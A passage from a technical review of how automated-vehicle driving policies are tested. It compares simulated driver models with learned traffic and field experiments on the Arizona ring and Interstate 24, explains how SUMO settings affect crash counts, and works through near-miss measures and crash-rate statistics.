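| UrbanDriver (learned) | 60.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 56.5 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| Recorded human path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

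On ordinary scenes the planners' ranking stayed the same, although PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion-Planner shrank from 8.4 points to 2.2. On hard scenes, Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF rose from third and fifth place to first and second, ahead of both PDM planners. Peng and colleagues conclude that learned planners do better in realistic traffic. This holds for four of the five learned planners, but the fifth, RasterModel, lost points on both sets of scenes.

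PDM-Closed has an advantage among IDM drivers because it plans with the same formula that drives the cars around it. It generates several candidate paths with the IDM, simulates each and picks the best by a score much like the benchmark's own. Learned planners can still outscore it in IDM traffic. *CaRL* (2025), which is unrelated to Poudel and colleagues' *CARL*, describes a purely learned planner that scored 93.1 on another set of nuPlan scenes. *MDG* (2025) reports a score of 92.1 for PDM-Closed on the same set.

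In the bottom row of the table, the automated vehicle repeats what the human driver did, so a sensible benchmark should give it a high score. Among IDM drivers, this human path scored lower than PDM-Closed on both sets, but among learned drivers it scored highest of all. This suggests that IDM traffic is a poor test of human-like driving. However, the human path fits in with the learned traffic by construction, because many of those vehicles replay the recording and the rest imitate it. Learned planners may also score higher in this traffic because they were trained on the same kind of recordings as the drivers around them.

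*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) discusses a 2025 experiment in which Hagedorn and colleagues replaced IDM drivers with learned ones for many nuPlan planners. Scores fell by different amounts and the planners' ranking changed, so IDM traffic had made planners look better than they were. Peng and colleagues instead found that many scores rose. The two studies differ on whether learned traffic is harder, but both show that the choice of drivers can change which planner scores highest.

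Some of the shift may come from the scoring. The same 2026 paper points out that several nuPlan rules compare the automated vehicle with the recorded human path. If the other vehicles react, following that path may no longer make sense, and a planner loses points for sensibly departing from it. Even in IDM traffic, these rules penalise planners that don't imitate people, and they can be changed without modifying the simulator.

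Varying the style of learned drivers changes planners' scores more than replacing IDM drivers with learned ones. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests planners among IDM drivers, SMART drivers and drivers trained by reinforcement learning. The last group has aggressive, normal and cautious versions that differ in a single setting. On one set of scenes, SMART used as a planner scored 36.8 among SMART drivers, 28.1 among IDM drivers, 23.7 among aggressive drivers and 10.0 among cautious drivers. A planner that follows the IDM also did worst among cautious drivers. Cautious traffic may therefore be a harder test than the aggressive traffic that some researchers treat as the hard case.

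### People drive differently behind an automated car

Learned driver models are still trained on recordings in which people mostly drove behind other human drivers. If people drive differently behind an automated car, neither the IDM nor a network trained on those recordings will reproduce that difference.

Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) studied how people drive around automated vehicles in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, using a driving simulator in Delft. Each of 47 drivers drove a route four times. The vehicles they met looked either automated or ordinary, and drove either in an automated style, with constant time gaps and strict obedience to the speed limit, or in a more variable human style. On the final 5.5 km, where they could not overtake, the drivers followed a car that slowed, stopped and sped up. The researchers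 fitted the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and a close variant to each drive.

When the car ahead looked automated, drivers stopped about 1.3 to 1.6 m closer to it. The paper's abstract also reports shorter time gaps behind automated cars, and the median gap was 0.45 s shorter in scenarios that combined the automated look with the automated driving style. But there was no reliable effect on the time gap in the statistical models that account for differences between drivers. Driving style had no reliable effect on stopping distance either. This is unsurprising, because the car ahead followed the same speed patterns in every scenario on the analysed stretch, and drivers had seen the automated style only earlier on the route.

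Even the evidence for a difference in stopping distance is modest, because the difference only just reaches statistical significance and the study tested many possible effects. Practice had a larger effect, with drivers stopping 2.1 to 2.5 m closer on their second drive than on their first. Drivers over 70 kept about 4 m more distance than the youngest group. A test that includes drivers of different ages therefore covers more variation than one that adds a special rule for following automated cars.

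Simulations in which people follow automated cars differently from human-driven ones may have the difference backwards. Reddy and colleagues found only two such simulations, and both assumed that people leave more room behind an automated car. One gave drivers a time gap of 2.4 s behind an automated car and 1.8 s behind a human-driven one, and the other added up to 10 m of distance. In recordings from Waymo's cars, which Reddy and colleagues also review, people followed an automated car slightly more closely than a human-driven one, at 2.23 s instead of 2.38 s. In a field test they cite, people who trusted the technology followed more closely and sceptics followed from further back, but only when they could tell that the car was automated. Averages can hide these changes because the two groups offset each other.

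In the usual ring test, only one human driver directly follows the automated car. If that driver's minimum gap were 1.5 m shorter, the uniform speed of the 22-car ring would rise only slightly, from 4.82 to about 4.89 m/s. The effect on the automated car's safety could be larger, because this driver is the most likely to run into it.

Zhang and Talebpour (2023), in *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions*, studied recordings from a test track in Texas. Nine drivers each followed a car that reproduced either a human driver's speeds or the smoother speeds of an automated controller, without being told which. The gap to the car ahead differed most between the two cases, and acceleration least.

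Zhang and Talebpour then fitted the IDM to each drive. None of its five constants differed reliably between the cases, so the IDM without noise did not capture the change. When they added white noise to the acceleration, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.38 m/s² behind a leader with human speeds and 0.11 m/s² behind one with automated speeds. At their time step of 0.1 s, these give noise intensities Q of about 0.015 and 0.001 m²/s³. The exact drop is uncertain because they chose the noise that gave the smallest average error in speed, and adding noise usually increases that error.

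The drivers did not know what they were following, so they were responding to smoother driving rather than to automation itself. Simulated drivers in the ring have the same noise behind a perfectly steady automated car as behind an erratic human one. If real drivers become steadier behind a smooth car, the simulation adds too much disturbance directly behind the automated car and may underestimate how well a smooth policy calms the traffic.

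### Putting real people in the loop

Another option is to replace some of the simulated drivers with people. In *Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which miniature cars on a 1:14 scale track share one simulated road with purely virtual cars. A central computer collects every vehicle's position and sends each driver a view of the others. People can control either kind of car from driving simulators, so nobody gets hurt in a collision.

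One experiment used a line of eight cars, four driven by people and four by a controller that uses the speeds of both the lead car and the car ahead. All speeds are scaled up to full-size traffic. In one run, the lead car travelled at 10 km/h and briefly changed its speed by about 3 km/h. The automated cars reduced the disturbance as it passed along the line, while the human drivers amplified it, especially the driver at the back.

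In another run the lead car slowed to 1 km/h, waited 20 seconds and sped up again. Three collisions followed, although the drivers knew the scenario and had been told to drive conservatively. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that their controller cannot prevent rear-end crashes when half the cars have human drivers. But the lead car braked at only 0.28 m/s² for nine seconds. Drivers on a road would seldom hit anything under those conditions, so the collisions may have more to do with the difficulty of judging distance on a screen than with the controller. Only four people took part, too few to estimate how often such crashes happen.

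The testbed is most useful for finding behaviour that nobody thought to model. It is much less useful for training a policy, which needs hundreds of hours of driving, or for repeating a run exactly, because people learn from one run to the next.

### Why simple drivers are still useful

The most practical reason to keep the IDM is that it is fast to compute. One 300-second ring episode needs 66,000 acceleration values, and the 2,000 episodes that Wu and colleagues used to train each policy need about 132 million. The IDM produces each value with a few arithmetic operations. A learned model that generates all the vehicles' paths has to run a large network repeatedly, which is one reason Peng and colleagues let theirs control only some of the vehicles.

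The IDM also lets researchers calculate before a test whether the ring is unstable, how fast a wave will grow and what the best possible speed is. With a learned driver, they have to estimate these from simulation, and a surprising result could come from the policy being tested or from a quirk of the driver's neural network.

A driver model written as a formula also lets testers change one thing at a time. They can double the time gap and leave everything else alone to see what the time gap does. A learned model can have a control too, such as the one that makes drivers aggressive or cautious in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, but one setting changes many habits at once.

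Simple driver models also stay predictable in situations that no recording covers. If a policy under test stops on an empty motorway, an IDM driver brakes by its usual formula, perhaps too hard, while a learned driver may react unpredictably. The problem gets worse in longer runs. The Sim Agents Challenge and Peng and colleagues both score eight seconds of driving, but an episode on the ring lasts five minutes, and a small wave takes about half a minute to double. A model can therefore score well over eight seconds and still produce unrealistic waves or none at all. Learned drivers are the better choice for junctions and cut-ins, which last only seconds. For stop-and-go waves, the IDM with varied drivers and added disturbances is the safer choice until someone has tested learned drivers over several minutes.

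## How the simulated results compare with experiments on real roads

The simulated ring copies the Arizona track experiments of Stern and colleagues, which measured how one controlled car affected stop-and-go waves produced by human drivers. In November 2022, several of the same researchers tested the idea with 100 controlled cars on a motorway near Nashville.

### One controlled car on a real ring

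In Experiment A, which had 21 cars, a stop-and-go wave appeared after 79 seconds. At 126 seconds, FollowerStopper began controlling the speed of one car. It holds a target speed unless the gap to the car ahead gets too short. The researchers then changed the target speed in steps.

| Part of the run | Length | Speed variation (standard deviation) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per vehicle-km) | Throughput (vehicles per hour) |
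|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wave | 79 s | 1.87 m/s | 18.8 | 1.66 | 1,809 |
| Wave, no control | 47 s | 3.31 m/s | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| Target 6.5 m/s | 96 s | 1.69 m/s | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| Target 7.0 m/s | 70 s | 0.67 m/s | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| Target 7.5 m/s | 55 s | 0.64 m/s | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| Target 8.0 m/s | 68 s | 1.56 m/s | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| Target 7.5 m/s again | 48 s | 1.14 m/s | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
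| Control off | 104 s | 1.44 m/s | 17.4 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

Compared with the period when the wave was present, the best interval had 80.8% less speed variation, 42.5% lower fuel use, 14.1% higher throughput and almost no hard braking. With a target speed of 8 m/s, the controlled car was faster than the traffic, so it kept braking and the wave returned. The wave faded when the target went back to 7.5 m/s and reappeared after the human driver took over again. Chance is unlikely to explain why the wave followed the controller's settings this closely, so the car very probably caused the change.

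The size of the effect is less certain. The headline figures come from the best of five controlled intervals, which lasted about one and a half laps. When the researchers returned to the same 7.5 m/s target, fuel use fell by 32% and throughput rose by 6%. Throughput was highest after control ended, perhaps because the drivers had got used to the track and followed more closely. The controller may therefore not account for all of the 14.1% gain in throughput.

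In Experiment B, a trained human driver took the place of the controller. An outside observer calculated the average speed of the previous lap, and the driver tried to hold that speed without hitting the car in front. Experiment C had 22 cars and used the proportional-integral controller, which needs no outside observer. The table compares each wave with the best interval under control.

| Experiment | Who controlled the car's speed | Speed variation | Fuel | Hard braking | Throughput |
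|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FollowerStopper | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| B | Trained human | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| C | Proportional-integral controller | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

The human driver achieved about half of FollowerStopper's fuel saving, which means much of the benefit comes from how the car is driven and does not need automation. The comparison is rough because the wave in Experiment B was weaker to begin with. Experiment B also shows the effect of ending control most clearly, because speed variation, fuel use and hard braking all returned almost exactly to their earlier levels once the driver went back to closing gaps. Throughput, however, settled at 1,908 vehicles per hour, higher than the 1,828 before control, which again suggests that some of the gain came from the drivers.

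Experiment C had the weakest result for traffic flow. The flow of the 22 cars was 2,160 vehicles per hour before the wave and 1,711 under control. The controller removed the first wave, but a second one formed while it was running. The controller bases its target speed on the car's average speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap, so the target is probably too low at first when a wave has just slowed the traffic.

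The setup limits what three runs can show. The researchers used one track, and the drivers were university employees told to close gaps. A person steered the controlled car half a car's width further out than the others so that the driver behind could swerve past it in an emergency. All the drivers knew that this car would switch between human and automatic control. In Experiment A, the observers also supplied the target speed.

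### The track against the simulated ring

The real drivers were much faster than the simulated ones. Before the wave in Experiment C, the 22 cars averaged about 7.1 m/s, while 22 IDM drivers with the common constants can circulate at no more than 4.8 m/s. Even during the wave, the real cars averaged 5.8 m/s. If real drivers also stop 2 m apart, their time gap was about 0.7 s, compared with the 1 s usually used in the IDM. The 4.15 m/s that worked well for FollowerStopper in Wu and colleagues' simulation would have slowed the real traffic considerably.

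In the simulation, FollowerStopper often failed even when its target speed was well below the uniform speed, whereas on the track it did best when its target almost matched the average speed of the traffic. People may really differ from the IDM in this way, or the interval on the track may have been too short to tell, since a small wave on the simulated ring grows only about threefold in 55 seconds.

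After control ended, waves returned within two minutes in Experiments A and B. This fits the IDM better than Dufour and colleagues' noise-driven model, in which traffic may stay smooth for minutes. However, the traffic was not perfectly smooth when control ended, and a noise-driven model can also produce an early wave by chance.

The simulated gains in flow did not carry over reliably to the track. In Poudel and colleagues' simulated test with harsh disturbances, FollowerStopper raised the flow by 23% and the proportional-integral controller by 28%. On the track, the changes were +14.1% and −2.5%, so the order reversed. The proportional-integral controller also made the controlled car brake harder in that simulation, while on the track hard braking by all the cars fell by three-quarters. This contradiction is weaker than the one about flow because the two braking measures are different.

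### Preparing controllers for Interstate 24

For a motorway test, the researchers needed to simulate stop-and-go waves on a motorway. They first modelled a section of Interstate 210 in Los Angeles in detail. With 10% of vehicles automated, a learned policy cut fuel use by 25% in the simulation, but Vinitsky (2022), in *From sim-to-real*, calls the simulated waves "very unrealistic".

Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe a simpler replacement. A car with data loggers recorded its speed in ordinary traffic on Interstate 24. In the simulator, the first vehicle in a single lane repeats one of these recordings, followed by an automated vehicle and a line of IDM drivers. Replaying a fixed recording introduces little error here, because a real lead car would rarely react to the cars behind it.

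The IDM drivers had a time gap of 1.24 s, a maximum acceleration of 1.3 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2.0 m/s². By the stability criterion, a line of these drivers is string unstable at all speeds below about 20 m/s. The acceleration noise is zero in the table of constants, although the text describes adding noise. The disturbances therefore probably came from the recorded leader, rather than from noise as on the ring.

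Jang and colleagues simulated the policy they chose for the road, with one vehicle in 25 automated. In a simulation using a recorded stop-and-go wave, the policy cut fuel use by 17 to 23%, from 6.2 to between 4.8 and 5.1 litres per 100 km, and lowered average speed by about 2%. It saved only 3% behind a bottleneck and nothing in free-flowing traffic. They used a single recorded speed profile each for the wave and the bottleneck, so we can't tell from these results how much savings vary between jams.

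Moving from simulation to real cars required several changes. The fleet consisted of Toyota RAV4s, Nissan Rogues and Cadillac XT5s, and the manufacturers' systems give outsiders different kinds of access (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*). The researchers could command an acceleration directly on the Toyotas, but on the other two models they could only change the settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control. The learned policy for those two models therefore chooses a set speed and a gap setting. Its inputs include whether there is a vehicle ahead, but not that vehicle's distance or speed, the two measurements that the ring policies depend on.

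A single car can see only the traffic near it, so a central server sent each car a target speed based on reports from the fleet and a commercial traffic feed. The feed averages speeds over all lanes and about half a mile of road, and it ran about three minutes late. A wave moving backwards at 18 to 21 km/h travels about a kilometre in that time, so the server had to estimate each wave's current position.

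The researchers also had to limit the gap to the car ahead. A policy rewarded only for saving fuel can learn to stop, since stationary traffic uses little fuel. In their acceleration-based version, Jang and colleagues forced the car to speed up whenever the gap exceeded both 120 m and 6 seconds of driving, and to brake when it was too close to a collision. They also added lane changes based on recorded data, so simulated drivers could cut into the gap.

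Smaller tests had already shown that a policy can behave as intended and still fail outside the simulator. Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, moved seven roundabout policies from simulation to a 1:25 scale model city. The automated cars still slowed one stream of traffic to let the other through, as they had learned to do, but cars using policies from some of the training methods drove poorly or crashed.

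### What the roadside cameras measured

Along 4.2 miles (6.8 km) of the test road, 276 cameras on poles recorded every vehicle, so the researchers could examine traffic unrelated to their own fleet. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed result for one car. On the morning of 16 November, a Toyota RAV4 drove in the third of four lanes with a hand-written controller. The controller calculates one acceleration to stay safe, one to approach a target speed and one to anticipate the car ahead, and uses the lowest of the three.

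When the Toyota met a wave, it held a nearly steady speed for a time, and the drivers behind it also drove more steadily. The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² among the cars up to 1,400 m in front and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 m behind, a reduction of 52%. This is not directly comparable with the reductions of 50 to 81% in the three Arizona track experiments, which are for standard deviation, the square root of variance. On the motorway, the standard deviation fell by only 31%, from 4.4 to 3.1 m/s, so the effect was weaker than in any of the track experiments.

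The effect also faded with distance. The table gives the change in variance among the cars behind the Toyota, compared with the cars in front.

| Cars behind, up to | Compared with cars up to 1,400 m in front | Compared with cars up to 200 m in front |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% | −74% |
| 400 m | −52% | −70% |
| 600 m | −52% | −69% |
| 800 m | −41% | −63% |
| 1,000 m | −22% | −51% |
| 1,400 m | +5% | −34% |

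Speed swings began to reappear about 600 m behind the car. If 2% of vehicles are automated and a lane holds 40 vehicles per kilometre, the automated ones are 1.25 km apart, about twice the distance over which the effect lasted.

This effect is hard to separate from ordinary variation because the result covers one car, one wave and one morning, with no all-human rerun for comparison. The cars behind met the wave later and further back along the road than the cars in front, and it might have weakened by then anyway. Hayat and colleagues compare the Toyota's lane with the leftmost lane, where the wave continued through the whole area. But Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, found that waves on this road are usually milder in the two right-hand lanes than in the two left-hand ones, so some of the difference between the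 lanes would probably have been there without the Toyota. The evidence that the car calmed the traffic directly behind it is good, but the 52% figure is only a rough estimate.

The car in the recordings was also not always under automatic control. The system could first engage only above 20 mph (8.9 m/s), faster than any target speed in the Arizona experiments. It could disengage when another car cut in closely or the car ahead braked very hard. If traffic was then too slow for it to re-engage, the driver followed the computer's commands by hand while a researcher in the passenger seat monitored them.

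Several times the radar also lost track of the car ahead, which can happen on a bend or a slope. If the controller kept using the last measured speed, the automated car could settle below the speed of traffic and fall so far behind that the radar never detected the car ahead again. The researchers programmed the controller to treat the unmeasured gap as slowly growing, so that the automated car would speed up and close it. A simulation with perfect sensors would not reveal this problem.

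### Why an open road is harder

On a ring, the car directly ahead of the automated vehicle is also the last car in the line behind it. If the automated vehicle calms its followers, the traffic ahead of it eventually becomes calmer too, and the wave can disappear permanently. On a motorway, the automated vehicle affects only the traffic behind it. It can shield those drivers from a wave, but more waves keep arriving from the traffic ahead. A wave that it doesn't absorb leaves the test section, so researchers may never see whether it grows or dies out.

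An automated vehicle also needs a much larger gap to smooth motorway waves than waves on a ring. If the speed of the car ahead swings 4 m/s above and below its average with a period of P seconds, and the automated vehicle holds that average, the gap varies by 4P/π metres. For a small wave on the simulated ring, with a period of 26 seconds, this is 33 m. In one example from Interstate 24, Ji and colleagues show a car passing eight waves in 772 seconds, or one about every 97 seconds. The gap would then have to vary by about 125 m. They estimate that the experimental rings had roughly ten times as many waves per mile as real roads.

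Ji and colleagues cite field experiments in which other drivers moved into the large gap in front of the controlled car, and impatient drivers followed the car too closely. Each cut-in shrinks the gap and can force the car to brake, which may start a new wave.

Motorway traffic also rises and falls through the rush hour, so the right target speed keeps changing, whereas it stays constant during a run on the ring. Hayat and colleagues list the unknown target speed first among the practical difficulties. Without information from the server, their controller estimates the target from the recent average speed of the car ahead.

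Ji and colleagues estimated how much smoothing could achieve within a realistic gap, using data from weekday mornings over nine weeks in 2024. They reconstructed more than 500,000 vehicle paths from recorded speeds and calculated a smoother version of each, with the same start, finish and travel time. The smoother path could never overtake the original or fall more than a set distance behind it. With a limit of 32 m, smoothing cut estimated carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars by 6 to 11%, depending on the lane. With a limit of 161 m, it cut them by 10 to 14%, so much of the benefit needs only a slightly longer gap.

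With the 161 m limit, the result varied by day from 2.5% to 17.5%. The lowest came on a day when an incident had closed several lanes and the waves were severe. In very slow traffic the benefit could vanish, because no reasonable gap is long enough to absorb a deep, lasting slowdown. On the simulated ring, a policy can clear a jam in which cars stop completely, so ring results probably overstate what a policy can do in the worst motorway congestion.

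### Adaptive cruise control

Many cars already control their own speed, so it matters whether they reduce stop-and-go waves or make them worse. Lee and colleagues explain that adaptive cruise control holds the driver's set speed when no vehicle is close ahead. Behind a slower vehicle, it keeps the chosen gap without exceeding the set speed. The researchers add that commercial systems are designed mainly for safety and comfort, with less attention to traffic flow.

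Jang and colleagues name adaptive cruise control, along with human driving, as a cause of waves on real roads. The stability criterion shows how this can happen. For a system that keeps a constant time gap T, traffic is string stable only if the system's responses to its own speed and to the leader's add up to at least 2/T. At a gap setting of 1 s, the combined response must be at least 2 m/s² of acceleration for each 1 m/s change in speed, and at 2 s it must be at least 1 m/s². A comfortable system responds gently, so a short gap setting is likely to amplify waves and a long one is more likely to damp them.

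The Arizona and Interstate 24 experiments do not settle the question, because neither Stern and colleagues nor Hayat and colleagues compared an ordinary commercial system with a human driver. The 100-car test does show a way to use these systems. If the server lowers the set speed below the speed of the traffic, the car stops keeping up with the car ahead and a gap opens, much as it does with FollowerStopper.

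### How much of the simulated gain survived

In a table of earlier results, Ji and colleagues list fuel savings of 35% in simulation and 12 to 16% in the field for the learned controllers from the Interstate 24 project. The field saving is less than half the simulated one, and even it may be too high, because it is slightly above the 10 to 14% that the same researchers calculated for smoothing with complete knowledge of the traffic ahead. The field figure is still possible, since the two estimates use different fuel models and the calculated one starts from averaged speeds, which hide some of each car's acceleration. But the potential saving varies so much between mornings that a few days of testing cannot reliably measure an effect of this size.

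Fuel estimates also depend on the method. The same table lists a 15% reduction for the Arizona experiments, calculated with the US government's emissions model, while the loggers in the cars recorded savings of 22 to 42%.

The experiments best support the simulated finding that one steady car can reduce the speed swings of the drivers behind it. The track experiments also confirmed that a target speed slightly too high brings the wave back, and that the benefit ends soon after control ends. The measured speeds and the size of the gains differed from the simulated ones, and on the motorway the smoothing was local and temporary. No one has yet shown on an open road that a single car can clear a wave from all the surrounding traffic, as it does on the ring.

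## What the tests can show about crashes

Many papers on these tests also report how often the automated vehicle crashed. UAMP, for instance, completed every run of Cheng and colleagues' main comparison without a collision. A collision count of zero is hard to interpret because the modelled drivers follow formulas that keep them from hitting the car ahead, the simulator may override a dangerous command from the policy, and the test is far too short to contain crashes as rare as those on real roads.

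### How a simulator prevents crashes

A Krauss driver in SUMO always chooses a speed from which it can stop behind the car ahead. According to SUMO's *Car-Following-Models*, a passenger car normally brakes at no more than 4.5 m/s², which is a hard limit for Krauss drivers and a looser one for IDM drivers. When a car needs to brake harder, it can do so up to a separate emergency limit. The same page gives a default emergency limit of 9 m/s² for passenger cars, but SUMO's *Safety* gives a default equal to the normal limit. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 44 m to stop at 4.5 m/s² and 22 m at 9 m/s², so researchers who count crashes should set the emergency limit themselves and report it.

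SUMO also checks the commands it receives from outside. Researchers usually run the driving policy in a separate program, which sends the simulator a speed or an acceleration at each step. By default, according to SUMO's *Change Vehicle State*, the car then drives no faster than the safe speed from the car-following model. For example, an automated vehicle may be doing 10 m/s, 15 m behind a car doing 8 m/s, when the policy's command is to stay at 10 m/s. With braking of 4.5 m/s², a minimum gap of 2.5 m and a reaction time of 1 s, the simplified Gipps formula gives a safe speed of 9.5 m/s, so SUMO slows the car down. A policy that never brakes could therefore finish a run without a collision because SUMO did the braking.

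Users control these checks through the *speed mode*, a number in which each binary digit turns one check on or off. The default, 31, keeps every check on, and 96 turns them all off. Lane changes have a separate setting, which by default makes the automated vehicle respect other drivers' safe gaps. Readers can learn little from a crash count unless the paper states both settings.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) sensibly keeps SUMO's safety checks on for the human-driven vehicles and turns them off for the automated one, so any crash the policy causes appears in the results. When SUMO drove the automated vehicle for comparison, it had no collisions in any reported case, whether or not the other drivers had random imperfections. A learned policy can therefore at best match SUMO's collision record in these cases.

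In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, a longer version of the study, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) argue that learning alone cannot guarantee collision-free driving because crashes are so rare. They add hand-written rules meant to ensure that the automated vehicle is never responsible for a crash. Tests with these rules measure the learned policy and the rules together.

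### Crashes that come from the settings

A modelled driver with default settings never looks at a phone, falls asleep or runs a red light. The tests therefore never include a driver who has failed to notice the automated car, although such drivers cause many real crashes.

SUMO users can cause crashes on purpose by making drivers ignore other vehicles at an intersection with a chosen probability, drive on after a light turns red, accept smaller gaps when changing lane, or misjudge how hard the car ahead can brake. *SafeLight* (2022), a study of traffic-light control, raised the probability that drivers ignore vehicles already in the intersection, which produced plenty of crashes. Two controllers can reasonably be compared under the same setting, but the crash count is not an estimate of a crash rate, because raising the probability further would produce more crashes with no change in the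 controller.

Other simulated crashes are artefacts of the simulator's settings. By default, SUMO records a collision whenever the gap to the car ahead falls below the vehicle's minimum gap, even if the cars never touch. The default minimum gap is 2.5 m. If a separate program runs the IDM with the common minimum gap of 2 m and the researcher leaves SUMO's value at 2.5 m, SUMO records collisions between cars standing normally in a queue.

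Acceleration noise can have the same effect even when the two values match, because it makes stopped cars creep forwards. With Q = 0.2 m²/s³, an IDM driver stopped 2 m behind the next car would move about half a metre closer within a few seconds. SUMO has an option to count only cases where bumpers meet, and any test with noisy drivers should use it.

The simulation's time step can also cause crashes. Drivers in the Krauss model may hit the car ahead if their time gap is shorter than the step, which is 1 s by default. The average time gap fitted to drivers in Shanghai was 0.88 s, so giving Krauss drivers realistic time gaps without shortening the step could cause crashes unrelated to how people drive.

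After a crash, SUMO by default moves the rear car ahead to the next stretch of its route. This takes a car out of the queue, so a policy that causes crashes might even improve traffic flow. SUMO also ignores collisions inside intersections unless the user turns on a check for them, which affects tests such as the figure eight.

### Measuring near misses

Because crashes are rare or unreliable in these simulations, researchers often measure how close the vehicles came to crashing. The two most common surrogate safety measures compare the gap s with the closing speed Δv. SUMO's *SSM Device*, the guide to the simulator's tool for recording them, defines them for one car following another as

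time to collision = s / Δv

required braking = Δv² / (2s)

Both formulas assume that the car ahead keeps its speed, and neither measure applies when the car behind is no faster.

| Situation | Time to collision | Required braking | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, 15 m behind a car doing 8 m/s | 7.5 s | 0.13 m/s² | 1.5 s |
| 30 m/s, 25 m behind a car doing 20 m/s | 2.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 0.83 s |
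| 30 m/s, 5 m behind a car doing 30 m/s | none | 0 | 0.17 s |

By default, SUMO counts a time to collision below 3 s or required braking above 3 m/s² as a conflict. A driver closing on the car ahead at 10 m/s can be in conflict by time to collision but not by required braking. A driver 5 m behind a car at the same speed is not in conflict by either measure, yet is in more danger. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the driver takes one second to react, the gap shrinks to 2 m and the cars are then closing at 6 m/s. Avoiding a collision would now take braking of 15 m/s², which no ordinary car can manage. *Integrating Naturalistic Insights in Objective Multi-Vehicle Safety Framework* (2024) also notes that tailgating can look safe on one measure and critical on another.

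Allowing for reaction time helps in some cases. SUMO can calculate the required braking with a one-second reaction time as Δv / (2(TTC − 1 s)), where Δv is the closing speed and TTC is the time to collision. For the driver closing at 10 m/s, this gives 3.3 m/s² instead of 2.0. This measure still does not capture the tailgater's risk, so a test should also report the time gap.

Papers also differ in their formulas. Poudel and colleagues print the formula for required braking without the factor of ½. If their code also omits it, their values are twice what SUMO would report. Their controllers would still rank in the same order, but the values could not be compared with SUMO's threshold of 3 m/s².

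SUMO saves only the worst value in each encounter by default, and many papers report the worst value of a whole run. That value tends to get worse as the run gets longer, even if the policy drives the same way, because a longer run has more chances to contain a bad moment. Comparisons of two policies should therefore use equal distances.

### How well near misses predict crashes

Near misses, or conflicts, are much more frequent than crashes, so if the two were closely related, a short test could be enough to learn a lot about safety. The evidence from simulation is mixed. Gettman, Pu and colleagues simulated traffic at 83 intersections with traffic lights for *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation*, a 2008 report for the US Federal Highway Administration, and compared the number of conflicts with crash records. The simulated conflicts explained 41% of the variation in crashes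 between intersections, while a conventional formula based on traffic volume explained 68%.

Applying such a relationship to an automated vehicle is even harder, because the number of near misses per crash depends on how often drivers fail to react in time. An automated vehicle that reacts within a tenth of a second might have many short times to collision but few crashes. It might also have a fault, such as failing to detect a stopped vehicle, that causes a crash after few near misses. A ratio measured among human drivers is unreliable in both cases.

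Simulated near misses also depend on the driver model. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, IDM drivers kept longer times to collision than real drivers, so a policy tested among them has fewer close calls than it would on a road. Surrogate measures are most useful for comparing policies in the same simulated traffic, where the model's errors affect every policy, though not always equally.

### How many crash-free miles are enough

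If a policy crashes at an average rate of r per mile and the crashes are independent, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so

95% upper bound on the crash rate ≈ 3 / n

The automated vehicle in the ring test travels about 1.45 km (0.9 miles) in 300 seconds at the uniform speed of 4.82 m/s. Ten runs without a crash cover about 9 miles, which shows only that the vehicle probably crashes less than once every 3 miles.

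The rate of fatal crashes is the hardest to bound. US roads have recently had about 1.1 to 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. To show with 95% confidence that a policy's rate is below 1.2, testers would need 3 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles without a death, or about 273 million to show that it is below 1.1. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8 billion miles at the current human rate.

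Driving 250 million miles on the ring would take about 280 million runs. A program that calculated 100 million IDM accelerations per second could simulate them in about two days, not counting the policy's own calculations, so computing power is not the main obstacle. But all those miles would be driven at about 17 km/h in a single lane, among drivers who almost never make mistakes. The formula would give a very low crash rate that applied only to the ring, not to a city street or a motorway.

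### Making rare events common

Another approach, called *importance sampling*, is to simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then correct for this. Each crash counts as p/q of a crash, where p is the probability of the other drivers' behaviour in that run under a model of normal driving, and q is the probability of the same behaviour in the altered test.

For example, suppose that drivers cut in dangerously once every 100,000 km and the policy crashes after one in 100 of these cut-ins. It crashes once every 10 million km, so ordinary simulation would need a billion kilometres to produce 100 crashes. Testers could instead make the drivers cut in dangerously once per kilometre. 10,000 km would then produce about 100 crashes, each counting as 1/100,000 of a crash. The estimate is 100 / 100,000 / 10,000 km, which is again one crash every 10 million km, from a test 100,000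 times shorter.

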